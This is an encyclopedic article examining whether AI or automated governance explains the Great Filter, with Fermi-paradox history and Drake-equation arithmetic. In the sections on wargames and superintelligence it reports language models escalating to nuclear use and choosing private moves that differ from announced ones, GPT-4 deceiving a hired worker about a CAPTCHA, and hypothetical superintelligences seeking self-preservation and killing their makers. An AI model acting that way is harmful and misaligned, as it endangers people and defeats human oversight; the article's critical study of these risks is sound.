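# Artificial intelligence and automated governance as explanations of the Great Filter

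## The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Great Filter is the set of steps that together make it very rare for dead matter to become a civilisation visible from afar. The term comes from the economist Robin Hanson's online essay *The Great Filter* (1998), which is about an older puzzle, the Fermi paradox. The Galaxy holds about 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. Civilisations could have arisen around a great number of these stars, yet astronomers have found no trace of one. Some step between lifeless matter and a visible civilisation must therefore be far harder than it looks.

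Several writers have since proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) is part of the filter. Some suggest that AI destroys the civilisations that build it, others that it removes their reasons to expand or makes a stagnant or mistaken government permanent. Most of this literature is speculative, and all of it generalises from a single civilisation whose future is still unknown.

### Fermi's question

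Over lunch at Los Alamos, most likely in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) printed letters from the three men who ate with him, who all remembered the question coming more or less out of nowhere. One of them, Herbert York, also remembered Fermi estimating how likely an Earth-like planet is, then life on it, then something like humans, and then how long high technology lasts. The same chain of estimates became familiar a decade later as the Drake equation. On York's account, Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York recalled him suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisation might not last long enough for it to happen. The last suggestion places the obstacle in the future of civilisations like humanity's,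 though York told Jones that his memory of these remarks was hazy and that Jones should probably discount them.

Fermi never published on the subject. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2015) traces the argument now named after Fermi to Michael Hart, who published it in 1975.

### Why even slow travellers should have arrived

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four kinds: space travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they came and left. He rejected all four and concluded that humanity is probably alone in the Galaxy.

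Hart used a short calculation to argue that extraterrestrials have had enough time to reach Earth. If a species sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light years, and the colonies there later send out more ships, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses. The time roughly doubles if each colony waits about as long as its founding voyage took, but the Galaxy is about ten billion years old. The ships would need fusion rockets carrying some nine times their own weight in fuel, but no exotic physics, and the crews would have to accept that their descendants would finish the trip.

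Michael Hart argued that aliens' choosing not to visit Earth explains their absence only if every species makes that choice at every stage of its history after it becomes capable of interstellar travel. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have cared only for spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might not have. Even if the Vegans never changed, their neighbours at Procyon and Altair need not have shared their interests. This argument is relevant to every proposal that AI explains the Great Filter.

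Frank Tipler replaced the crews in Hart's argument with machines. His 1980 paper, published in Catalan in 1981 as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, relies on the von Neumann machine, a device that can build anything, including a copy of itself, from raw materials and a program. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that such a machine is possible in theory. Tipler calculated that a chemical rocket carrying one could swing past Jupiter and the Sun and reach a cruising speed of about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.0003 of the speed of light. The probe would take more than ten thousand years to reach a nearby star, where it would mine asteroids and comets, build copies of itself and its rocket, and launch them at the next stars. At that pace the machines would explore the whole Galaxy in 300 million years. The senders would pay only for the first few probes, which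 Tipler priced at three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

Faster probes take much less time. If they travel at a twentieth of the speed of light between stars five light years apart, and need a century to copy themselves, each hop takes 200 years and the front advances a fortieth of a light year per year. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it takes about four million years.

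Tipler's probe carries a machine of roughly human intelligence. He thought humanity already had adequate rockets and lacked only the computers to start at once. AI was therefore first used in this debate as a reason to expect visitors. Anyone who now uses AI to explain their absence has to explain why it stops civilisations before they, or the AI itself, can reach other stars.

Others have repeated the calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in *Where Are They?* (2008), an essay on the search for life on Mars. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports a figure from the astronomer Jason Wright's new textbook, and the paper *Eternity in six hours* (2013) cites a range for slow starships.

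| Estimate | What travels | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Time to span the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Crewed ships that found colonies | 0.1 | 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses |
| Bostrom | Self-copying probes | 0.1 | A couple of million years |
| Tipler | Self-copying probes, fast | 0.05 | 4 million years |
| Bostrom | Self-copying probes | 0.01 | 20 million years |
| Tipler | Self-copying probes on chemical rockets | 0.0003 | 300 million years |
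| *Eternity in six hours* | Slow starships | Well below 1 | 50 million to 1 billion years |
| Wright, in Centauri Dreams | Probes that move from star to star | About that of the Voyager craft | 2 billion years |

Estimates of the time needed to spread across the Galaxy differ by a factor of about three thousand, but even the longest is a fraction of the Galaxy's age, so a more accurate value for ship speed will not resolve the Fermi paradox.

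The assumptions behind the whole table are easier to attack. Gray lists several: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that they would settle Earth, and that they would still be there millions or billions of years later. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, questions whether the probes could copy themselves at all. If such objections succeed, there is no paradox for AI or anything else to explain. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, argues that the problem remains the field's central one, whatever it is called.

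### Hanson's nine steps

Hart wanted to know whether anyone else exists. Hanson turned the same observation on humanity's own prospects. He wrote down a best guess at the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the visible universe, and warned that the list was incomplete:

1. The right star system, with organic chemistry
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
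4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multi-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonisation explosion

Hanson used "explosion" to mean an expansion at close to the speed of light that takes up most of the usable matter and energy in its path. If one had reached this region of space, it would be easy to notice. Colonists might wrap stars in solar collectors or take Jupiter apart, but astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies very well as dead physical processes. Hanson counted a billion trillion stars in the part of the universe from which an expansion could have reached the Solar System by now. As far as anyone can tell, none of those stars has produced one. At least one step toward such an expansion must therefore be extremely improbable, or several steps must be improbable enough together.

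Considering other galaxies makes the filter larger, because even if life began only once per galaxy, we would still need to explain why no civilization has spread here from a neighbouring one. Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* describes the astronomer's recent model of this version of the problem. The model uses a single rate at which intelligent life appears, a single speed at which it spreads, a starting time, and an allowance for the expansion of the universe.

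Hanson expects that some of those able to reach step 9 would do so, and he bases this on evolution. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could, and a move needs only a few willing individuals. Even if most of humanity's descendants preferred to stay at home, a minority would still go. Hanson's argument requires a society with enough internal competition for many of its members to hold alternative views and act on them. A government that could permanently remove this condition everywhere would remove the reason to expect expansion. Hanson mentions a permanent ban on colonisation, alongside self-destruction, as a way for humanity to fail.

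### Early and late filters

An early filter is the part of the Great Filter before humanity's present stage, and a late filter is the part after it. Together they must be strong enough to explain why astronomers see no other civilisations, so if biologists find that the early steps were easier than thought, the late filter must be stronger. If life, complex cells and intelligence come easily, the Galaxy has produced many civilisations like humanity's and something has stopped all of them before astronomers could detect them.

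Bostrom drew the conclusion that made the argument famous: he hopes that probes find Mars sterile. Microbes that had arisen there independently would show that life starts easily, and would shift probability towards a late filter. Fossils of something like a small mammal would be far worse. The candidates for an early filter are, for him, steps that happened only once on Earth and took a very long time after the conditions for them were in place. The origin of life qualifies, and so does the change from simple to complex cells, which took some 1.8 billion years. (That humanity exists doesn't make either step likely, since only planets where they succeeded have anyone to wonder about it.)

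The danger a late filter poses to humanity depends on how much of the total filter it accounts for. It can be measured by the pass probability, the chance that a civilisation at humanity's stage goes on to spread visibly among the stars. In September 1996 a correspondent suggested to Hanson that the filter might lie ahead, and that AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems "or the whole thing comes down". Hanson's reply, *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), put the pass probability in that case at 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. The 1998 essay describes a much milder possibility, in which there are eleven steps, nine of them biological, with an average chance of one in a hundred each. The combined chance is 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>, low enough to explain the absence of visible civilisations among a billion trillion stars, yet humanity still has about a one percent chance of getting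 through. If biology accounts for the entire filter, that absence places no upper limit on the pass probability.

Hanson suspected that most of the filter lies in biology. He thought people who placed it in social behaviour were mostly engaged in wishful thinking, because they gave no reason why nearly every civilisation should behave the same way. His view is compatible with AI being one hard step among several, a more modest claim than that AI alone explains the silence.

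### Steps that allow another try

Some steps on the path can be attempted repeatedly. Hanson calls these "trial and error" steps. For example, molecules in a warm pond can fail to start reproducing today and have the same chance tomorrow, for hundreds of millions of years. A "discrete" step, such as a star system forming with the right sort of planet, either succeeds within a short time or never does.

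He illustrated an odd property of trial-and-error steps with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks in order by guessing. Without the time limit, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly every attempt fails, but in the rare ones that succeed, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The last lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, yet successful burglars spend about the same time on both, because those who took longer ran out of time and aren't included in the averages. On average, about 0.24 hours also remain after the last lock opens.

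We can observe Earth only because life here got through the hard biological steps, so the time each step took reveals very little about how hard it was. Hanson found that the major changes in the fossil record are spaced roughly as the hard-steps model predicts. He guessed that there were seven to nine hard steps of some 0.3 billion years each, with a long list of caveats about ice ages, oxygen and missing rocks. The fit is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether biological steps account for the whole filter or a large part of it comes later.

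The step humanity now faces looks discrete, and Hanson treated it as one in which humanity either succeeds or destroys itself soon. This step can act as a filter only if failure is permanent, and most historical disasters have not been. After Rome fell, other people built other empires. Bostrom points out that a species on a planet a few billion years older than Earth could have collapsed a thousand times, recovered each time, and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. An AI accident that set a civilisation back ten thousand years would be a catastrophe for those who lived through it, but it would not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

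### Bostrom's two conditions

Even a final disaster is not enough if it strikes at random. Asteroids and supervolcanoes may kill some civilisations, but others will be lucky, and one lucky civilisation can fill the Galaxy. Bostrom thought technology a better candidate, because civilisations may all come to the same discoveries. He set two conditions for a technology to act as a Great Filter:

- Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover it.
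- The discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster.

To explain the Great Filter, AI would have to arise in nearly every civilisation and stop nearly all of them. It plausibly meets the first condition, because computers are useful for nearly everything, and Tipler argued that a species with interstellar radio will have sophisticated ones. The second condition is much harder to meet. Even if AI posed a one in ten or one in two risk to every civilisation, at least half would survive, and the silence would remain unexplained.

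Bostrom uses "existential disaster" for any outcome that either wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. His examples include a superintelligent AI with destructive goals and a permanent totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and mind-control technologies to prevent revolution. Under such a regime, billions of people might survive without anyone ever leaving Earth.

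### What astronomers have looked for

The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter both rest on the absence of alien technosignatures, and this absence is much better established for some kinds than for others. A technosignature is any observable trace of technology, such as a radio signal, waste heat or an artefact.

Radio searches have the longest history but still leave large gaps. Gray tallied the coverage of surveys up to 2015. The band most suitable for listening from the ground runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz. Surveys of much of the sky had examined 0.3 gigahertz of it, or about 3 percent, and targeted searches of 800 stars had examined 2 gigahertz, or about 22 percent. Telescopes also usually spent only minutes on each position and would have missed a transmitter that sends a brief pulse once a day. Later surveys have covered more, but the failure to detect a radio signal is still weak evidence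 that nobody is there.

A civilisation that captured much of its galaxy's starlight would have to give the energy off again as heat, making the galaxy glow in the infrared. The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) searched data from NASA's WISE satellite for such galaxies. Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported in 2015 that, of about 100,000 galaxies, none hosts a civilisation that turns more than 85 percent of the starlight into heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the share to be above 50 percent, and dust around young stars can produce the same glow. This is good evidence against civilisations that take over whole galaxies, but the search could have missed one that used a tenth of its galaxy's light or lived around a few million stars.

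Hardly anyone has looked for alien artefacts in the solar system. Centauri Dreams recounts that Robert Freitas searched the Lagrange points in the early 1980s and found nothing. At these points near the Earth and Moon, gravity lets an object keep its position, which makes them sensible places from which to watch Earth. As of April 2026, the promising work is on the Moon, where AI models have already identified human-made debris in Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter images and could also identify alien artefacts. Nobody can yet rule out a small, inactive probe on the Moon or among the asteroids. Hanson similarly conceded that small colonies in the asteroid belt could have gone unnoticed, but he thought that large-scale rebuilding of the belt would have been obvious.

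There is good evidence that nobody has visibly remade the Solar System, the nearby stars or the nearby galaxies. That evidence is also consistent with a Galaxy containing thousands of quiet civilisations, each on its home planet, or one full of ruins. A late filter therefore only has to explain why no civilisation has visibly expanded.

### AI and three ways to fail

AI here means software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, from sorting applications to writing programs. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No such system exists, and much of the literature on AI as a filter concerns what would happen if one did. Automated governance, which does not require ASI, is any arrangement in which software makes or largely determines public decisions, from rulings on benefits to national strategy.

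Writers on the subject propose three outcomes, and they often run them together under the word "catastrophe".

In the first, extinction, a civilisation dies out because of the AI it built, whether the AI kills its makers or gives them better means to kill each other. This explains why the makers never arrive, but not what became of the AI, which might be better at interstellar travel than they were. Hanson expected the fastest colonists to be machine intelligences.

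In the second case, the civilisation survives but never expands beyond its home system. This can be called "stagnation", even if the inhabitants are content. AI might cause it by meeting every want at home, or by making the civilisation's decisions and finding no reason to expand. Hart's objection about the Vegans applies fully here, because the preference for staying home would have to last for millions of years in every such civilisation.

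The third outcome is lock-in, in which nobody in a society can any longer change its institutions or values. Automated governance might produce lock-in without superintelligence if officials lose the ability or authority to overturn automated decisions. Lock-in would act as a filter only if uncorrected mistakes eventually destroyed the civilisation, or if it made permanent a decision not to expand into space.

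## How AI could destroy a civilisation before it settles other planets

AI might wipe out a civilisation in the interval between its first radio transmitters and its first self-sufficient colony. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that this is the fate of almost all of them. Michael Garrett is an astronomer at the University of Manchester, and the paper appeared in the journal *Acta Astronautica*. Its argument has four premises:

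1. Technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Galaxy, and each develops AI, and later ASI, early in its technical history.
2. AI can destroy the civilisation that builds it, either by speeding up a war or because an ASI gets rid of its makers.
3. AI improves much faster than spaceflight, so the danger arrives before any civilisation has a self-sustaining settlement on another planet.
4. A civilisation on a single planet has nowhere to escape to.

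Garrett concludes that almost all technical civilisations collapse within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable by radio.

The first premise is an assumption, as Garrett says at the outset. Even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the second premise doesn't meet Bostrom's condition that the disaster be almost universal. To meet that condition, Garrett supposes that every civilisation will badly misjudge what AI is about to do to it, because technology advances faster than anything in its earlier history.

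### War between automated armies

A war fought with AI could destroy a civilisation long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Garrett expects rival groups to weaponise AI and hand it more and more military decisions because it reacts faster than people do. A clash between such systems could escalate far beyond what their owners intended, even to global thermonuclear war. Garrett adds in The Conversation that states would willingly cede this power for a tactical advantage. Because the war would also destroy the AI systems, leaving no machines to travel to other planets, it is a neater explanation of the silence than a rogue ASI.

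AI could act as a filter in this way only if it made such a war much more likely and the war permanently destroyed the civilisation. Researchers can't use real crises to test whether AI makes war more likely, so they have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries and recorded the models' decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which copies of one language model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation wrote a short private rationale and then picked from a list of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three starting situations (calm, after an invasion, after a cyberattack), with ten runs of each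 combination.

Average escalation was higher at the end than at the start in every combination of model and scenario, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its score in the calm scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02, on a scale where a nuclear action adds 60 points and a conciliatory one subtracts 2. All the models built up their armed forces. One model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be helpful and harmless. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, and one of its justifications ended, "We have it! Let's use it." The other four models had been given that training, and nuclear actions never exceeded 0.21 percent of their total. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none.

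Those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a more demanding game between two nuclear-armed superpowers. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before each move, a model had to assess the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. It then announced one action publicly and chose one privately, which could be different. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action had changed. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

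Tactical nuclear weapons came into use in 95 percent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games reaching full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

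Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the accident rule raised it to full nuclear war. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem more peaceful than it was under a deadline.

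These results support part of what Garrett says. Three models from three companies used nuclear weapons in almost every game, and the two accidental wars illustrate how a conflict can escalate beyond what anyone intended. But Garrett is worried about speed, which the game didn't test because both sides wrote out their reasoning at length before every move. No people played the game, so there is no human baseline, although Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The scenarios also encouraged conflict, since in some of them a model was told that its opportunity might not come again, or that its country faced defeat by a fixed turn.

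Payne points out that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues describe a more realistic danger, in which officials keep the formal authority but come to carry out a model's advice with very little thought. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) concerns ways to contain escalation by these models, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing of models to proliferation and arms control.

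None of this shows that a collapse would be permanent, and Garrett gives no reason to expect that survivors could never rebuild. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a preprint by Celia Blanco and colleagues, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, in which civilisations could collapse from resource depletion or random disasters, but not from AI. According to NDTV's *What Could Save Civilisation From Collapse?*, seven of the ten futures collapsed in every one of 200 runs, yet even the least active of the ten had working technology for about 38 percent of the time. The model is simple and assumes much about how recovery works, so we can't use it to judge whether anyone would rebuild after a nuclear war.

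### Displacement by a superintelligence

An ASI could destroy a civilisation more thoroughly than ordinary AI could. Garrett thinks that ordinary AI may depend on its makers, but that an ASI would not and would soon improve too fast for anyone to oversee. People take up space and energy that it could use for computation, so it might come to treat them as a nuisance and kill them quickly, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that people could stay useful by merging with machines, because bodies need constant maintenance and brains process information slowly.

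Mark Bailey had made a similar case a year earlier for a different audience. Bailey headed a department at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, and Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, a preprint, urges the intelligence agencies to take the possibility seriously. Its central comparison is with the Neanderthals. Advanced AI would amount to a second intelligent species on Earth, and the last time two such species met, only one came out of it. (Modern humans also interbred with Neanderthals, so even this precedent is not quite a story of extermination.)

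Bailey expects the objection that an AI, unlike an animal, would have no inherited urge to conquer, and answers it with two ideas from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have kind or even comprehensible aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate goals: to keep existing, to gather resources and power, and to improve oneself. An AI that can rewrite its own code therefore has a reason to do so, whatever its final goal. Repeated improvement could make it superintelligent, and by then it would be seeking many of the things its makers need.

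Orthogonality and instrumental convergence both give reasons to doubt that intelligence brings benevolence, but neither shows how likely an AI is to destroy its civilisation. Orthogonality allows harmless goals as readily as dangerous ones, and it does not predict which a real system will have, because that depends on how people build and train it. Instrumental convergence provides a motive to compete for resources, but such competition need not kill everyone. As evidence that systems already depart from their designers' aims, Bailey cites an episode in the safety testing of GPT-4, in which the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. This episode shows deception in a small task, which is far from enough to establish a rule about every civilisation in the Galaxy.

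Bailey reaches AI by ruling out other threats. Natural disasters seem too rare; by one estimate, the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes is below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, their owners fear retaliation, and humanity survived the Cold War. AI spreads easily and people understand it poorly, so Bailey considers it the best candidate left.

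But Bailey opens the same paper by warning against this kind of inference. Only survivors can look back on their history, so the absence of fatal disasters in it is weaker evidence than it seems that such disasters were unlikely. If that applies to asteroids, it also applies to the Cold War, since other civilisations may not have survived similar conflicts. Bailey also dismisses the possibility that life rarely arises, on the grounds that Earth should be a typical planet, but this overlooks the same bias. Without these two steps, the elimination leaves several candidates, including an early filter and the nuclear war that Garrett fears.

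### The race between AI and settlement

Garrett argues that the disaster comes so early because AI and spaceflight face different obstacles. AI depends mostly on computation and data, and it can in principle be used to improve itself. Spaceflight is constrained by energy, materials and a hostile environment, and a colony adds problems of medicine, behaviour and government. Garrett estimates that superintelligence is perhaps a few decades away, and a self-sustaining settlement many decades, possibly centuries.

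Events on Earth since then fit this ordering. The two wargame studies roughly show how fast AI has advanced. Rivera and colleagues had to leave out the list of past actions for one of their five models because it would not fit into the model's input. In Payne's games, two years later, the models tracked an opponent's reputation for as many as 40 turns and together wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. The studies were designed differently, so comparing them gives only an impression of progress. ASI still doesn't exist, and Garrett's date of 2040 for its arrival is a forecast.

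Nobody has yet lived beyond Earth without regular supplies from it, and nobody has been to Mars. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, from June 2026, describes plans for data centres in orbit as a tentative step towards self-sustaining industry off Earth, but says such industry is far beyond present abilities. If artificial superintelligence is developed at all, it looks likely to arrive before self-sustaining settlements on other planets.

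Garrett expects AI to advance faster than space settlement everywhere, as it has on Earth. Part of this pattern probably would repeat, since any creature that evolved in an atmosphere would find it hard to survive in a vacuum. But the difficulty of settlement also depends on local conditions. Humanity's nearest options are the airless Moon and the frozen desert of Mars, and Earth's gravity makes every launch expensive. A species on a smaller planet, with a second habitable world close by, might have had colonies for centuries before it built dangerous AI. Even a few such species would weaken Garrett's explanation, because it depends on AI coming before settlement.

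Garrett notes the irony that AI is likely to be a key tool in making settlement possible. A civilisation could use AI to get off its planet in time if there is a long period when AI can design rockets and run factories but can't yet overthrow anyone. A period of only a few years would probably be too short.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the mathematical economist Sergey Ivliev accepts that AI may ruin some civilisations but asks what happens to any that develop AI-run industry in space. They could easily send out small probes carrying their knowledge and perhaps some biological material. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 percent of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, or 12.5 million kilowatt-hours, a negligible amount for such a civilisation. This kind of backup could be ready much sooner than a city on Mars. But it would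 need an advanced AI to unpack it and rebuild the civilisation at its destination, which is a problem if AI destroyed the original.

### Whether Mars would be a refuge

Besides regulation, Garrett proposes settling other planets. A civilisation on several planets could survive the loss of one and learn from what went wrong. It might also test advanced AI at distant outposts without putting everybody at risk.

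A settlement on another planet would protect a civilisation from being wiped out by a war on Earth. Missiles built to cross an ocean can't reach Mars, and a colony there that could feed itself and make its own spare parts would survive the destruction of Earth, provided the combatants had no weapons on Mars. Distance would also protect the colony from an engineered virus, since a passenger would have to carry it there and would probably show symptoms during a voyage of half a year or more.

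An ASI that was still active after killing everyone on Earth could also threaten a colony on Mars. Software can reach Mars by radio in between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. The colonists would rely on computers for their air and water more than anyone on Earth does, and cutting every link with Earth would mean giving up the help that a young colony needs most. Even without a link, the ASI could physically travel to Mars. Garrett writes that machine civilisations would be especially well adapted to space and able to spread through the Galaxy despite long journeys, and Bailey imagines a hostile AI spreading in this way and eliminating biological rivals as it finds them. A system with those abilities could easily reach Mars, so the colony would be safe only if the ASI had no interest in it.

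If Mars is no protection against an ASI, settling it before an ASI appears makes little difference, and there is no special reason to expect the collapse within the first 200 years. A civilisation could settle a dozen planets and lose them all to an ASI later. It would have been visible in the meantime, and the ASI might be visible afterwards. The timing and refuge premises fit nuclear war well, but that is the disaster a civilisation is most likely to recover from.

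### Where the figure of 200 years comes from

Garrett checks the argument against the silence with the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake devised it in the 1960s to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals could be reaching us now:

N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>t</sub> × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the average number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of those on which a technical civilisation develops. L is the number of years for which a civilisation can be detected.

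Astronomers know the first three terms reasonably well, and their product is about 0.1, or one new suitable planet every ten years. For the next three Garrett adopts a product of 0.1 and says openly that this is optimistic. It means that one suitable planet in ten eventually produces a civilisation with radio. Multiplying the two gives one new civilisation per century:

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

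If each lasts 100 years, there is on average one at a time, and if each lasts 200 years there are two. Humanity is included in the count, so it has at most one neighbour on the air. (The same rate implies something like a hundred million civilisations over the Galaxy's ten billion years, and nearly all of them must have failed.)

The arithmetic is correct, but it includes nothing specific to AI, so a plague or an asteroid that ended the civilisation on the same date would give the same N. In the paper, L is 100 to 200 years *if* AI disasters have to strike before a civilisation settles other planets. The article in The Conversation gives less than 100 years, because humanity became able to exchange signals with the stars around 1960 and Garrett estimates that ASI will arrive around 2040. L is therefore the gap between two dates on one planet, one of them in the future, on the assumption that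 a civilisation ends at about the time its ASI arrives.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) assumes that a certain number of actors have the means to end civilisation, and that each has a small yearly chance of doing it. With a million actors and a chance of one in a billion each, the yearly risk is one in a thousand, and half of all civilisations are gone after about 700 years. Only one in 10<sup>24</sup> would last 56,000 years. The inputs are guesses, but readers can dispute them and work out the effect of changing them. For example, halving each actor's chance doubles the median lifetime. Garrett's argument about AI is weaker in this respect because it has no equivalent inputs, such as a yearly risk from automated weapons or a probability that an ASI turns on its makers.

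The silence is also compatible with lifetimes well above 200 years. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, asked how long civilisations could last without humanity having noticed any. On their most optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, the limit is about 5,000 years, which they stress is an upper bound and not a prediction. Garrett concedes that present radio telescopes cover too little of the sky at once to have much chance of detecting a handful of civilisations. They could easily have missed a few dozen. L also measures only how long a civilisation is detectable, so one that replaced its transmitters with cables would have a short L but might still be thriving.

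The optimistic assumptions about biology matter even more than L does. Garrett mentions that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the three terms from life to technology. The table compares Garrett's figure with a product of one in a million, chosen here only as an illustration.

| L (years) | N if the three terms come to 0.1 | N if they come to one in a million |
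|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.00002 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column, even if AI did no harm and each civilisation transmitted for a million years, at most times there would still be nobody in the Galaxy to hear.

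## How nearly universal the failure would have to be

AI could explain the silence only if it stopped virtually every civilisation that builds it, as Bostrom's conditions require. The required failure rate rises with the number of civilisations that have built AI.

### The chance that nobody gets through

Suppose that M civilisations reach humanity's stage, that each has the same pass probability p, and that the fate of one has no effect on the others. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them fail is

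(1 − p)<sup>M</sup>

If 1,000 civilisations each have a 1 percent chance of passing, the chance that none passes is about 0.004 percent, so a danger that stops 99 of every 100 civilisations would still almost certainly let at least one through. The pass probability would have to be about 0.07 percent for an even chance that none of the thousand passes.

| Civilisations at humanity's stage | Pass probability that gives an even chance of silence |
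|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 10 million | 0.000007%, or 1 in 14 million |

When the pass probability p is small, the chance that no civilisation passes depends only on the product of M and p, which is the average number that pass. That chance is 37 percent if the average is one and 5 percent if it is three. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, state the Great Filter in this form for the whole observable universe. They multiply the number of planets that could support life by the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like humanity's, and by the pass probability. The silence means the result can't be very large.

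Garrett's optimistic values for the Drake equation give the Galaxy one new civilisation a century, or ten million in a billion years. For the filter to explain why we see none, fewer than about one in ten million could pass it. A billion years is, if anything, a short period to consider. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) cites an average age of about 7 billion years for the Galaxy's rocky planets. If technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, other civilisations would have an average head start of 2.5 billion years.

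Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at humanity's stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even then, about ten out of ten million civilisations would survive, and any one of them could fill the Galaxy. The failure rate would have to be even higher to explain the absence of civilisations from other galaxies too. At Garrett's rate, the billion trillion stars that Hanson counts would produce about 10<sup>17</sup> civilisations in a billion years, and practically all of them would have to fail.

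These required failure rates depend on the optimistic assumptions about biology. If life, intelligence and technology arise on one suitable planet in a million instead of one in ten, the Galaxy produces only about 100 civilisations in a billion years, and an even chance of silence requires a failure rate of 99.3 percent. That is still very high, but a dangerous enough technology might cause it, so AI is most plausible as a filter if the rarity of civilisations already explains much of the silence.

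### How a yearly risk compounds

The pass probability sums up everything that happens to a civilisation before it spreads, and a small risk that recurs every year can make it very low. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, worked this out for engineered diseases in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. If E actors can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is

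(1 − P)<sup>E × y</sup>

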